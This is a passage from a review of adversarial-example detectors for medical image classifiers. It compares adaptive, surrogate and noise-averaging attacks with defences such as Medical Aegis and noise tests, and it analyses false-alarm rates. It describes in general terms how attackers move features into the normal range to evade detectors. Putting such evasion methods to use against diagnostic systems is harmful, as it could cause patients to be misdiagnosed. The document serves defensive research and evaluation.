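Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison between chest X-rays and CIFAR-10 with their adaptive version of BIM. Against ordinary BIM, all five detectors had been perfect on X-rays and most had been weaker on photographs. The AUCs against the adaptive version, in per cent, were as follows.

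| Detector | CIFAR-10, budget 8/256 | CIFAR-10, budget 16/256 | Chest X-ray, budget 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 30.1 | 24.0 | 71.3 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 58.7 | 54.1 | 48.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 82.7 | 76.4 | 0.0 |
| SVM | 87.9 | 85.8 | 16.7 |
| Neural network | 87.3 | 80.7 | 31.8 |

Four of the five detectors now did worse on X-rays than on photographs, although the attacker's budget on X-rays was at most an eighth as large. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of medical features, which also lets an attacker easily move them back into the normal range.

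Doubling the budget on CIFAR-10 made the adaptive attack harder to detect with all five detectors, because the attacker had more room to adjust the features. The same change had made ordinary attacks easier to detect.

The detection advantage that Ma and colleagues measured for medical images depends on the attacker ignoring the detector. However, the very low AUCs on X-rays need careful interpretation, because a detector with an AUC of 0% separates clean and adversarial images perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order.

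### Attackers who know the defence

In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) tested five published defences for medical images against attackers who knew how the defences worked. They rebuilt the defences, including the detectors of Li and Zhu and of Li and colleagues, and checked that each performed about as well against ordinary attacks as originally reported. They then attacked each defence with perturbations no larger than those in its original paper. The attacker had the trained weights for both detectors, but knew only the design of one of the other defences and had to compute the perturbations for it on surrogate models.

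The attack on Li and Zhu's detector pulled the features of chest X-rays towards the centre of the clean X-rays' features. Accuracy fell from 90.4% against the ordinary attack to 4% against this one. This appears to be the accuracy of the detector, not the diagnosis, because it was 95.2% on clean X-rays and Levy and colleagues had set the detector to flag 5% of those. If so, the detector flagged 4% of the adversarial X-rays and about 5% of the clean ones, which made it useless against this attack.

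The reported AUC for this defence also fell, from 96.9% to 0%. This AUC probably measures the accuracy of the diagnoses, because the same comparison includes an AUC of 12.5% for an attacked classifier with no detector. An AUC of 0% would then mean that the classifier ranked every healthy patient as more likely to be ill than every sick one, rather than that adversarial images again looked more normal than clean ones.

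Li and colleagues' system, which combines adversarial training with a detector, was harder to defeat. Levy and colleagues' attack first looks for the wrong diagnosis that is easiest to reach, then makes the scan look typical of that diagnosis to both the classifier and the detector. Accuracy fell from 52.1% to 14.1% on retinal cross-sections and from 45.4% to 19.4% on chest X-rays. These figures cover the whole system, so errors include misreading or rejecting a clean scan as well as accepting and misreading an adversarial one.

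The starting figure of 52.1% is close to the 55% implied by Li and colleagues' error count at the larger of their two budgets, which suggests that Levy and colleagues used that budget. The system made about half as many errors at the smaller budget, so the result on retinal cross-sections may not apply to smaller perturbations.

The other three defences, which try to make the classifier itself robust, also failed. Levy and colleagues conclude that hospitals should secure their networks and use digital signatures instead of relying on such defences. A scanner can sign each image as it creates it, so any later change to the pixels invalidates the signature. This protects the image from then on, however cleverly the attacker chose the perturbation.

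### Scans that look too normal

The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC at or near 0% on all three kinds of image against Yao and colleagues' adaptive version of PGD, because the attack made the altered scans look more normal than clean ones.

Clean scans are rarely close to the centre of their own distribution. If a layer has 100 activations, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the training images averages about 100, because each independent direction contributes 1 on average. If the activations also follow a bell curve, about 95% of clean scans have a squared distance between 73 and 130. A scan that is half as far from the mean in every direction as a typical clean scan has a squared distance of 25. A detector that flags only large distances would rate it as very safe, even though hardly any clean scan is that close to the centre.

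On Yao and colleagues' X-rays, nearly every adversarial scan scored below nearly every clean one. A two-sided test with a lower limit just below the clean scores should therefore have caught almost all the adversarial scans. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Levy and colleagues report trying this. The Mahalanobis detector's collapse shows that its one-sided rule fails, but the distances may still have contained enough information to detect the attack.

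An attacker who expected a two-sided test could stop pulling the features inwards once they reached a typical distance. Carlini and Wagner's attack on a kernel density detector for handwritten digits similarly aimed only for the median score of clean images. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors, and for one of them they found it hard to push the scores below those of the original photographs. That detector therefore had an AUC of almost exactly 50%, but it still missed nearly every attack. Matching a typical distance may take little effort on medical images, because their features are so easy to move in either direction, but neither medical study tested this.

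A defender could make evasion harder by checking two measures at once. On retinal photographs, Yao and colleagues' adversarial images were closer to the centre than clean images by Mahalanobis distance, but many still had lower kernel density, meaning fewer images nearby. Clean images close to the centre would normally have many neighbours, so this combination might reveal an attack. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to bring both scores into their normal ranges while keeping the wrong diagnosis.

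## How much the attacker must know

Ma and colleagues tested detection on white-box attacks, which use the classifier's weights, and most of the attacks that later evaded such detectors also used those weights. Transfer attacks, which use a surrogate model instead, change the diagnosis less often, but some detectors also catch them less often, even when the attacker doesn't try to evade detection.

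### From full knowledge to a public network

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do | Who has tested medical detectors against it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's weights and the detector | Lower the detector's suspicion score directly | Levy and colleagues |
| The classifier's weights only | Make the features look like those of clean scans in general | Yao and colleagues |
| The classifier's architecture and training images | Train a surrogate and attack that | Yao and colleagues |
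| Only a public network trained on photographs | Attack the public network | Apparently nobody |

Levy and colleagues consider full knowledge realistic because the classifier is usually part of a product, and an attacker could buy the product and extract the network.

An attacker who can only submit images and see the diagnosis can still build a surrogate. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) describes how to copy a medical classifier that returns only its top prediction. The attacker sends the classifier publicly available medical images and trains a first copy on its answers. The attacker then uses that copy to help guess labels for more images, and uses those images to train a better copy.

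Keeping the detector secret may not help much either. In *Dual-Domain Adaptive Input Perturbation Sensitivity for Adversarial Example Detection*, the attacker used half of the defender's training images to train a copy of a CIFAR-10 detector. Attacks designed to evade the copy cut the real detector's AUC from 91% to 63%, and every image still fooled the classifier. When the attacker gave evasion more weight, the AUC fell below 50%.

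### Hiding with a surrogate

Yao and colleagues tested whether their adaptive attack still works without the target's weights. They trained surrogate models and ran BIM on them. They describe the attacker as knowing only the target's architecture, but they trained the surrogates on the same images as the target, so the attacker also has the target's training data.

The budget was 4/256, four times that of their main white-box tests. For each kind of image, they attacked two networks, a ResNet-50 and the older VGG-16. Each cell below gives the result for ordinary BIM, then for the adaptive version. The detector columns show AUCs and the last column shows the share of attacks that produced the wrong diagnosis, both in per cent.

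| Images and target | Kernel density | Local intrinsic dimensionality | Mahalanobis distance | SVM | Neural network | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, ResNet-50 | 98.7 → 78.0 | 99.5 → 68.0 | 100 → 9.1 | 92.1 → 16.9 | 100 → 43.8 | 83.2 → 68.2 |
| Retina, VGG-16 | 72.3 → 50.9 | 81.5 → 64.6 | 89.6 → 18.2 | 48.1 → 28.8 | 95.2 → 16.7 | 88.6 → 73.2 |
| Chest X-ray, ResNet-50 | 92.6 → 89.4 | 79.5 → 71.5 | 95.4 → 85.9 | 24.1 → 11.4 | 99.5 → 79.5 | 85.8 → 76.4 |
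| Chest X-ray, VGG-16 | 46.4 → 34.6 | 81.3 → 49.4 | 89.2 → 8.6 | 73.6 → 41.3 | 98.5 → 69.5 | 98.3 → 88.9 |

On retinal photographs, attackers could hide their perturbations well even without the model's weights. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC fell to 9.1% with ResNet-50, though a two-sided test might again catch many of the perturbed images.

Hiding from the detectors was much less effective on chest X-rays with ResNet-50. AUC fell by only 3 points for kernel density, about 10 for Mahalanobis distance and 20 for the neural network. When the attacker had the model's weights, the same attack lowered all three AUCs much further with a quarter of the budget. For this target, it is hard to support Yao and colleagues' conclusion that their attack also gets past most of the detectors without the weights.

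The X-rays can't explain the difference, since hiding worked against the VGG-16 trained on them. An unusually poor surrogate could also be the reason, because Yao and colleagues don't report repeating the test with other surrogates.

When the attacker did not have the weights, hiding the perturbation also made the attack less likely to succeed. The success rate fell by about 15 percentage points on retinal photographs, from about 83% to 68% against the ResNet-50, and by about 9 points on X-rays. An attacker who cannot query the target model would not know which images it had misdiagnosed.

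These failures make the AUCs harder to interpret, because Yao and colleagues evaluate detectors only on images that changed the diagnosis. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also discarded failed attacks when they tested their detector, which caught about 99% of attacked chest X-rays with a ResNet. It caught 86% when they included the failures and the scans that the classifier had misread before the attack. Their attacks were white-box, so failures were fairly rare for most methods. Failures are common when attackers use surrogates, so a detector's score depends more on whether researchers count them.

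### Ordinary attacks that became harder to detect

In the surrogate experiment, two detectors also did worse than guessing against ordinary attacks, in which the attacker doesn't try to evade detection. On chest X-rays, the SVM detector had an AUC of 24.1% with ResNet-50, and kernel density had 46.4% with VGG-16, where guessing would give 50%. Both detectors had scored 100% against white-box BIM on X-rays with ResNet-50, and Yao and colleagues report white-box scores near 100% for most detectors with VGG-16 too.

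This is more surprising because the surrogate attacks had four times the budget of the white-box attacks. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, a study of cancer imaging, found that detectors catch large perturbations more accurately than small ones, so the larger budget should have made the surrogate attacks easier to detect.

The SVM learns from examples of attacks, so it may have learned a pattern that appears in white-box attacks but not in transfer attacks. This explanation fits kernel density less well, since kernel density measures only closeness to clean images.

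A transfer attack may shift the target model's features less. In the earlier example with three activations, eight steps at a quarter of the original strength left the scan in the middle of the clean diseased scans, where a feature-space detector would be unlikely to flag it. Attacking through a surrogate could reduce the shift in the same way, though real transfer attacks probably also shift features in other directions, which could make them easier to detect again.

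The other three detectors did better. Against ordinary transfer attacks on all four targets, the AUC was at least 95.2% for the neural network and at least 89.2% for Mahalanobis distance, and it ranged from 79.5% to 99.5% for local intrinsic dimensionality. These detectors examine many layers of the target, whereas kernel density and the SVM examine only the penultimate layer. Earlier layers may contain traces of a transfer attack that are missing from the penultimate layer, though Yao and colleagues did not test this.

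Lu and colleagues found a similar drop on handwritten digits. They tested a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality against an attack that makes the network very confident in its wrong answer. The detector flagged 46% of adversarial digits computed on the target network, but only 31% of those computed on another network. About 98% of the transferred digits still fooled the target. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged at most 23% of the transferred photographs, but most of those photographs did not fool the target, so missing them did less harm.

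Some tests of transfer attacks look better for the defender, but they used large perturbations. *Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021) used a VGG-16 surrogate and a budget of 16/256, and its detectors had AUCs of at least 97.8% on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Li and Zhu's surrogate tests had a budget of about 13/255.

*USAD* (2026) reports very strong detection of transfer attacks on non-medical images, but its method evaluates images together in batches, with 50 per batch in its ImageNet tests. A hospital usually needs a decision about one patient's scan.

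When attackers ignore the detector, one that catches white-box attacks may still miss attacks by people who know less, even though researchers often treat the white-box attacker as the most dangerous. Having the model's weights helps an attacker change the diagnosis, but it also lets the attack push the target's features far beyond the normal range, which makes it easier to detect. An attacker who has only a surrogate model might get past a penultimate-layer detector by accident. The near-perfect AUCs that Ma and colleagues report may therefore not hold for transfer attacks, even when the attacker ignores the detector.

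### What makes a good surrogate

In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) measured how the surrogate's training affects the attack. They trained pairs of networks, computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on one with a budget equivalent to about 2.5/255, and tested them on the other. They measured success by how far the target's diagnostic AUC fell, so a lower AUC means a more damaging attack.

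Attacks on retinal photographs transferred much better from the surrogate to the target when both networks were pretrained on ImageNet. When the two had the same architecture, the attack cut the target's AUC from 94% to 0% with pretraining, and from 86% to 44% when both networks started from random weights. When the architectures differed, the AUC fell to 24% with pretraining and 55% without it.

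Attacks built on a surrogate with random initial weights did little harm to a pretrained target, whose AUC stayed at 80% even when the two networks had the same architecture. Similarity between the networks therefore seems to matter more than whether the target is pretrained. On chest X-rays, attacks transferred better between two pretrained networks than between two randomly initialised ones. The opposite was true on microscope images of lymph nodes, where pretraining had not improved the classifier.

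The training images matter too. Bortsova and colleagues trained randomly initialised surrogate models on different sets of retinal photographs, then used them to attack a target model with the same architecture.

| Surrogate's training images | Target's AUC after the attack |
|---|---|
| The same as the target's | 44% |
| Different ones, equally many | 56% |
| Different ones, half as many | 75% |

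Yao and colleagues started their surrogates from ImageNet weights and trained them on the target's training images, both of which probably helped the attacker. A hospital that trains on private scans should be harder to attack. Bortsova and colleagues did not study whether the attacks that succeed would be harder or easier to detect.

Testing with only one surrogate can also make a target look safer than it is. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 3,540 pairings of 60 networks that recognise fake images, and found that attacks made with one surrogate can have a low success rate even when the target is vulnerable to attacks made with another.

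An attacker can also combine surrogates. Levy and colleagues attacked a classifier with a built-in noise filter this way, without using its weights. They averaged the perturbations from several surrogates, chose the most effective adversarial images, and cut the target's accuracy on chest X-rays from 85.5% to 3%. Choosing the most effective images probably made the attack look more reliable than it would be on an arbitrary patient's scan.

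### An attacker with only a public network

The easiest attack to prepare would need only a network that anyone can download, such as a ResNet-50 with its ImageNet weights. That network sorts images into everyday categories and has no output for "healthy" or "diseased". The attacker could instead choose a healthy patient's scan as a guide and perturb a sick patient's scan until the network's features for the two are similar. Yao and colleagues tried attacks with guide images, but used the medical classifier itself to compute the perturbations.

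Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) came close to testing this attacker in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*. They used 100,000 photographs to compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. It changed the classifier's answer for about 80% of skin images and 50% of chest X-rays. It made the classifier label most X-rays "normal", so it could change the answer only for the half that showed pneumonia.

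Minagi and colleagues suspected that attacks made without medical images would work because medical networks stay similar to the ImageNet networks they start from. That similarity would also help an attacker who has only the ImageNet network. But their attack used the medical classifier's own weights, so it shows only that an attacker doesn't need medical images. They measured how often the perturbation changed the classifier's answer, not whether a detector would catch it.

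No published study appears to measure how easily medical detectors catch perturbations computed on a network trained only on photographs. Dong and colleagues note that even basic studies of surrogate attacks on medical systems are scarce. The more recent *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) covers 3,500 combinations of medical images, networks, attacks and budgets, but it compares attack success with image quality, not with detectability.

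To fill the gap, researchers could attack one medical classifier with perturbations from four sources: the classifier itself, surrogates trained on its own images, surrogates trained on another hospital's images, and the unmodified ImageNet network. They should use the same scans and perturbation budgets for each source, test attacks with and without hiding them from the detector, and try several surrogates of each kind. They should also compare detectors trained on white-box attacks with those trained on transfer attacks, to see whether new training examples would fix failures like the SVM's.

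The results should include the share of all attempts that both change the diagnosis and pass a detector set to a 10% false-alarm rate. For example, if perturbations computed on a public network changed only 20% of diagnoses, but 90% of those scans passed the detector, the attack would succeed on 18% of scans. A white-box attack that changed every diagnosis but got only 5% of scans past the detector would succeed less often.

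## Whether better detectors can hold, and how many false alarms they raise

Yao and colleagues designed an adaptive attack for medical images that evaded nearly every detector they tried it on. Some of the same researchers then built a defence called Medical Aegis, which withstood that attack and more direct ones in their own tests. Newer detectors also score highly, but not all of them have been tested against attacks designed to evade them. Even a detector that withstood such attacks might be of little use to a hospital if attacks are rare, because almost all of its alarms would then be false.

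### Medical Aegis

Yao and colleagues repeated their stress test on retinal photographs with a perturbation budget of 4/256. The attack could raise the average activation by only 7% in the first block of a ResNet-50, but by 481% in the penultimate layer. An attacker trying to avoid detection therefore has the least control over the early layers, where traces of the attack may remain.

Medical Aegis has two parts. One, called Cushion, compresses each scan as a JPEG before it reaches the classifier. Compression discards fine detail, including much of the perturbation. Without compression, the attacker could raise the penultimate activations by 481%. JPEG quality 90 limited the increase to 199%, and quality 70 limited it to 54%. The full system uses quality 80, which lowered a VGG-16's diagnostic score on clean images only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

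The other part, Shield, is a set of neural networks, one for each diagnosis. If the classifier labels a scan healthy, the "healthy" network uses the scan's features at four depths to accept or reject it. During training, PGD perturbs scans with other diagnoses so that this network will accept them, and the network learns to reject them. This is adversarial training applied to the detector instead of the classifier.

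Yao and colleagues then tested four adaptive attacks, each with 100 steps and a large budget of 16/256. The AUCs for ResNet-50, in per cent, were as follows.

| Attack | Retina, Shield alone | Retina, full system | Chest X-ray, Shield alone | Chest X-ray, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the features of one clean scan | 97.6 | 100 | 97.8 | 100 |
| Imitate clean scans at every layer | 97.7 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 100 |
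| Target Shield's own score | 90.6 | 99.1 | 90.2 | 100 |
| Target Shield's own score, with shrinking steps | 92.5 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 100 |

The attacks that imitate clean scans do not use the detector. For the attacks that target Shield's score, the attacker had all of its parameters and computed gradients through the JPEG step as if compression left the image unchanged, which is a standard approximation.

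The early layers seem to help. With VGG-16, a Shield that used only the shallowest of its four layers kept an AUC of 99.9% against an attacker who had its parameters, while one that used only the deepest layer fell to 41.9%. But several detectors that failed against the earlier adaptive attack also used early layers, so the adversarial training probably matters too.

### Reasons to doubt the result

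On retinal photographs, an ordinary attack did more damage than any adaptive attack. The form of CW that limits the total size of the perturbation cut the full system's AUC to 92.3%. Tramèr and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when an adaptive attack does no better than an ordinary one, since an attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary attack. The comparison is not exact, because this form of CW limits the perturbation in a different way from the adaptive attacks. Yao and colleagues suspect that Shield has overfitted to adaptive attacks.

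A similar defence for photographs has already failed. It also used one adversarially trained detector per category and consulted the one for the category the classifier chose. Tramèr and colleagues thought its designers had done everything right and expected it to survive, but they cut its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11%, with perturbations limited to 8/255 and 5% false alarms. The designers' own attack had needlessly raised the scores of every wrong category's detector, when only the chosen category's detector decides whether the image passes.

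That mistake cannot have affected the tests of Medical Aegis, which used two diagnoses and so had only one possible wrong answer. But the strongest attack in those tests adds the classifier's loss to the detector's score, and Bryniarski and colleagues found that trying to fool both at once can be inefficient. The paper also describes this attack as reducing Shield's score, although Shield accepts scans with high scores. This is probably a wording error, because the attack pushed the AUC of a Shield with only deep features below 50%, which an attack in the wrong direction would be unlikely to do.

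Tramèr's proof gives a more general reason for caution, since a detector that caught every perturbation up to 16/256 would yield a classifier that resists every perturbation up to 8/256. Li and colleagues' best adversarially trained classifier correctly diagnosed only 17.5% of retinal cross-sections attacked with perturbations up to about a third that size. The comparison is loose because the images differ, but a classifier that resisted every perturbation up to 8/256 would be a large advance on what medical classifiers have achieved.

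No independent group appears to have published an attack on Medical Aegis. The nearest evidence concerns a defence like Cushion. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed a single noise pattern that disrupts seven models for microscope images of tissue. A filter that removes fine detail prevented most of the damage, but when they recomputed the pattern to account for the filter, it lowered the accuracy of all seven models even with the filter in place. The filter also blurred the tissue, which they consider unacceptable for diagnosis. They did not combine the filter with a detector, so their result weakens only the case for using Cushion alone, which Yao and colleagues already concede is not enough.

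### Adding noise to expose an attack

Malatyński and Jaworek-Jakowska propose a simpler method that needs no trained detector. They add weak random noise to a scan eight times, take the median result, and flag the scan if the classifier's output changes by more than a threshold. They expect noise to disrupt a precisely computed perturbation while hardly affecting the diagnosis of a clean scan. The standard threshold is twice the standard deviation of the changes that noise causes in clean scans.

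In the main test, the noise had a standard deviation of 3% of the brightness range, or about 7.7/255. The perturbation budgets for FGSM, BIM and PGD were between 0.1% and 1% of that range, so the noise was several times larger than the perturbations. The tests covered chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain MRI, each with three networks. On average, the method caught 94.8% of successful attacks and flagged 3.0% of clean scans. With a ResNet, the detection rate ranged from 81.7% for FGSM on retinal photographs to 99.8% for DeepFool on brain MRI.

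The detection rate on chest X-rays, including failed attacks, was 86.1%. It rose to 98.0% on the 429 of 624 images for which the classifier's original output was closest to the correct answer. A hospital could not select scans this way because it does not know the correct answer in advance.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that noise neutralises the perturbation because it changes the perturbation far more than the scan. That cannot be the full explanation, because in a linear model the effects of the scan, the perturbation and the noise add up. The noise mostly cancels itself out, and the perturbation's effect remains. Noise can undo an attack only because real networks are not linear, and how well it does so probably depends on where the attack stops.

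In these tests, the attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped, which left the image close to the boundary between the two diagnoses. An attacker might defeat this detector by letting an ordinary attack run for longer. The networks convert a score $s$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If an attack stops at a score of 0.2, or a 55% probability of disease, and noise lowers the score by 3, the probability falls to 6% and the detector flags the scan. If the attack instead continues to a score of 8, the same drop changes the probability only from 99.97% to 99.3%, so the diagnosis looks stable. However, noise may lower a higher score by more, so only an experiment can show whether this attack would work.

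### Attacks that plan for the noise

The conclusion of the noise paper claims an "inability to craft an adaptive attack", but Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did not try to craft one. They argue only that an attack resistant to noise is difficult to make. Researchers have had a standard technique for making such attacks since 2018, called expectation over transformation. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient for several noisy copies of the image and follows the average:

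$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Here $f_r(x)$ is the network's output when the random noise is $r$, and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are separate draws of the noise. The resulting perturbation works on average across the noise the defender might add. Tramèr and colleagues used this technique against a defence that randomly deletes pixels and then reconstructs the image. Averaging over 40 random deletions at each step cut the classifier's accuracy from 35% to 15%.

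Averaging over noise does not always let an attack evade detection. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) introduced a detector for photographs that adds noise and measures how the gaps between the categories' scores change. The detector still caught most attacks that averaged across 100 noisy copies of the image. Tramèr and colleagues traced this to the detector's suspicion score, which is the sum of two parts. Averaging reduces only the first part, which is large when noise easily changes the network's answer, as it does for an image just across the boundary. The second part is large when the network is unusually confident, as it is after a long PGD attack.

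They therefore altered each image to bring its scores close to those of a clean image from another category, so that its classification would be neither too fragile nor too confident, and averaged this objective over the noise. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the altered images. The detector's designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4% in that setting.

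In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) independently broke the same detector with a similar attack. They recorded the average scores of clean images in each category, with and without noise, and made the adversarial images match both. The detector caught at most 2.2% of them, even when it was allowed to reject 5% of clean images. They then trained a new detector on these attacks, and it caught 62.7%. When they targeted the new detector, it caught only 1.7%. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the final detector caught 2.9%.

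The rule in the medical paper is not new either. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a 2019 detector that combines two tests, one of which rejects an image if Gaussian noise significantly changes the predicted probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues broke that detector as well.

All of these results come from small photographs, and the attackers had larger budgets than in the medical noise tests. The medical version could therefore be harder to evade, although the features of medical images are also easier to steer. Noise does not reliably stop attacks on medical systems. *When Background Matters* (2026) describes an attack on medical models that process both images and text, which remained effective after a defence added Gaussian noise to the images. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska expect their method to be weaker against visible patches, though they say a radiologist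 would easily notice these.

### Other recent detectors

Several other detectors from 2025 and 2026 have been tested against attackers who know about them, but on photographs rather than medical images. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes such a test and finds that a detector trained only on PGD still recognises attacks such as CW and AutoAttack. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses attacks that aim to fool the classifier and the detector together. If a hospital replaces its classifier, the number and distribution of activations may change, and a feature-space detector built for the old classifier may no longer work. GraphRectify adapts the existing detector to the new network.

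*Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences* (2025) reports stable accuracy on ImageNet photographs against four ordinary attacks of varying strength. These results provide little evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who targets it.

Some detectors don't use the classifier. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts match, to compare each image with a few prepared captions. A hospital could add this detector to a classifier even when the hospital can't access the classifier's internal activations. But anyone can download CLIP, so an attacker who knew or guessed the captions could compute gradients for the detector too.

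*USAD* gives this group's most detailed results against adaptive attacks. Its batch test limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches. Against an attack designed to lower its suspicion score, it flagged 81.8% of batches of 10 adversarial images and 99.8% of batches of 20. Larger batches help because the attacker has to make the whole group look normal. But this advantage disappears when attacks are rare. In batches of 50 where only a fifth of the images were adversarial, USAD flagged 35% of batches even when the attacker ignored the detector, and a single altered scan among 50 would be much harder to find.

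On medical images, Wang and colleagues trained two networks to recognise their noise pattern. The smaller one caught 99.66% of attacked images and flagged 1.31% of clean ones, and the larger one caught 99.78% and flagged 0.48%. They report no attack on either detector, although they had shown that an attacker who plans for a filter can get past it.

### How many alarms would be real

The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the detector. If a fraction $\pi$ of scans are altered, and the detector catches a fraction $d$ of these and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the clean ones, then

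$$\text{share of alarms that are genuine} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Nobody knows how often anyone attacks medical scans. Suppose that 10 out of 100,000 are altered.

| Detector | Altered scans caught | False alarms | Alarms for each altered scan found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test, average over all successful attacks | 9.5 | 3,000 | 317 |
| Noise test, X-rays with failed attacks counted | 8.6 | 3,000 | 349 |
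| Wang and colleagues, smaller network | 10.0 | 1,310 | 132 |
| Wang and colleagues, larger network | 10.0 | 480 | 49 |

About 0.3% of the noise test's alarms would be genuine. If a radiologist spent five minutes on each flagged scan, finding nine or ten altered scans would take about 250 hours. A detector set to the 10% false alarm rate common in medical studies would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

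The microscope figures may be worse in practice, because those models work on small patches of a slide. If a hospital cut a slide into 1,000 patches and tested each one, even the larger network would raise about five false alarms per clean slide. The hospital would have to combine the patch results for each slide before acting on them.

For half of the alarms to be genuine, the noise test would have to flag only about one clean scan in 10,500. Existing experiments are too small to show such a low rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ clean scans, the true rate could plausibly be as high as $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Ma and colleagues' perfect scores on retinal photographs come from at most 2,129 clean images, so they are compatible with 140 false alarms per 100,000 clean scans. To show a rate of one in 10,500, a detector would have to process more than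 31,000 clean scans without a false alarm.

False alarms make up a smaller share of all alarms when there is reason to suspect tampering. If an insurer checked a group of claims in which 1% of the scans were altered, almost a quarter of the noise test's alarms would be genuine. A detector may therefore be more useful for investigating suspicious cases than for screening every patient.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on what the hospital does next. Wang and colleagues suggest scanning the glass slide again. If the new image passes the detector, someone may have altered the stored file. If it fails, staff scan a known clean slide to see whether the problem is in the scanner or the patient's slide, and a pathologist makes the diagnosis. Repeating an X-ray or CT scan is a worse option because it exposes the patient to more radiation.

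### Unusual patients and new scanners

False alarms may be more common for some patients than others. A feature-space detector that measures distance from clean scans responds to anything unusual, whether an attacker or a disease caused it. Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this by adding synthetic lesions to retinal photographs and chest X-rays. The lesions were blobs with random shapes and textures, blurred edges and random positions. They then scored each image by its distance from the nearest cluster of clean images in the network's last layer. The results below are percentages.

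| Lesions added | Retina, AUC | Retina, diagnosis wrong | Chest X-ray, AUC | Chest X-ray, diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 medium | 84.9 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 small | 87.4 | 0.2 | 94.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 small | 94.6 | 0.7 | 98.1 | 10.0 |
| 3 large | 97.2 | 0.5 | 99.7 | 7.5 |

The score separated images with lesions from clean ones well, even though the lesions rarely changed the diagnosis. Yao and colleagues present this as a promising way to find abnormal images. For a hospital that wants to detect attacks, it is a problem, because a detector that relied on the score could also flag unaltered scans of patients with unusual lesions. Their adaptive attack works by lowering this same distance, so the detector could also accept a scan that an attacker had carefully altered.

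The experiment cannot show how often this would happen with real patients. Yao and colleagues used synthetic lesions because real examples of imaging artefacts, anatomical variations and unfamiliar diseases are hard to obtain. A random blob may stand out more than a real disease, or less than a pacemaker.

Patients with rare diseases are probably at particular risk, since the clean scans that define the normal range include few or none like theirs. An alarm could still help them. A classifier that has never been trained on a disease should not have the final word on it, and an alarm sends the scan to a doctor. The harm comes from interpreting the alarm as evidence of tampering. Under Wang and colleagues' procedure, a detector that responded to unusual tissue would flag the patient's slide both times and pass the reference slide. Staff would conclude that someone had contaminated the patient's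 slide. (Their own detectors learn to recognise a specific noise pattern, so they may be less prone to this mistake.)

A new scanner may change the contrast, sharpness or background noise of all of a hospital's images, and a detector calibrated on the old scanner could treat the difference as suspicious. *USAD* acknowledges that its test responds to any relevant change in the images, including harmless ones.

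The noise test would have the same weakness if a new scanner made the classifier's output less stable. If the changes in output for clean scans follow a bell curve, a threshold of two standard deviations from the average would flag about 5% of clean scans. If the new scanner doubled the spread and the hospital kept the old threshold, the detector would flag about 32%, or 32,000 of every 100,000 clean scans. The hospital could recalibrate the detector with scans from the new machine, but it would need enough scans that it knew were clean.

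### What a convincing evaluation must include

Tramèr and colleagues recommend devoting most of the evaluation to attackers who know the defence, and moving ordinary attacks to an appendix as a check that the detector works at all. An attacker who knows the defence should have access to the classifier, the detector and its threshold, and should directly target whatever makes the system accept a wrong diagnosis. If the detector uses random noise, the attack should average over that noise and continue after the diagnosis changes. The attack also needs enough steps and repeated attempts, because stopping early can make a weak detector look strong.

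Some simple checks can expose a badly designed attack. An adaptive attack should do more damage than an ordinary one under the same limits. Its success rate should also approach 100% as the perturbation budget grows, since an attacker with no limits could replace the scan with a clean one from another patient. Tramèr and colleagues spotted a weak evaluation of one defence for photographs partly because the attacks used in it still failed with a budget of 25/255. A natural next test for Medical Aegis would be to raise the budget beyond 16/256 until the attacks succeed. If they fail at every budget, the attacks are badly designed.

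Designers should also release the trained system so that other researchers can attack it, since the designers' own adaptive tests often miss weaknesses. A standard set of attacks cannot replace attacks by outside researchers, because the attack that works depends on the defence.

Researchers testing a detector should choose the clean scans as carefully as the attacks. They should use tens of thousands of clean scans from several hospitals and scanner models, including some not used to set the threshold. The scans should include rare diseases, implants, previous surgery and poor-quality images, with a separate false alarm rate reported for each group, because a low average can hide a high rate in a small group. Researchers should also report, for several plausible attack rates, how many alarms a hospital would receive in a year and how many would be genuine.

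## What easy detection says about the claim that medical models are especially vulnerable

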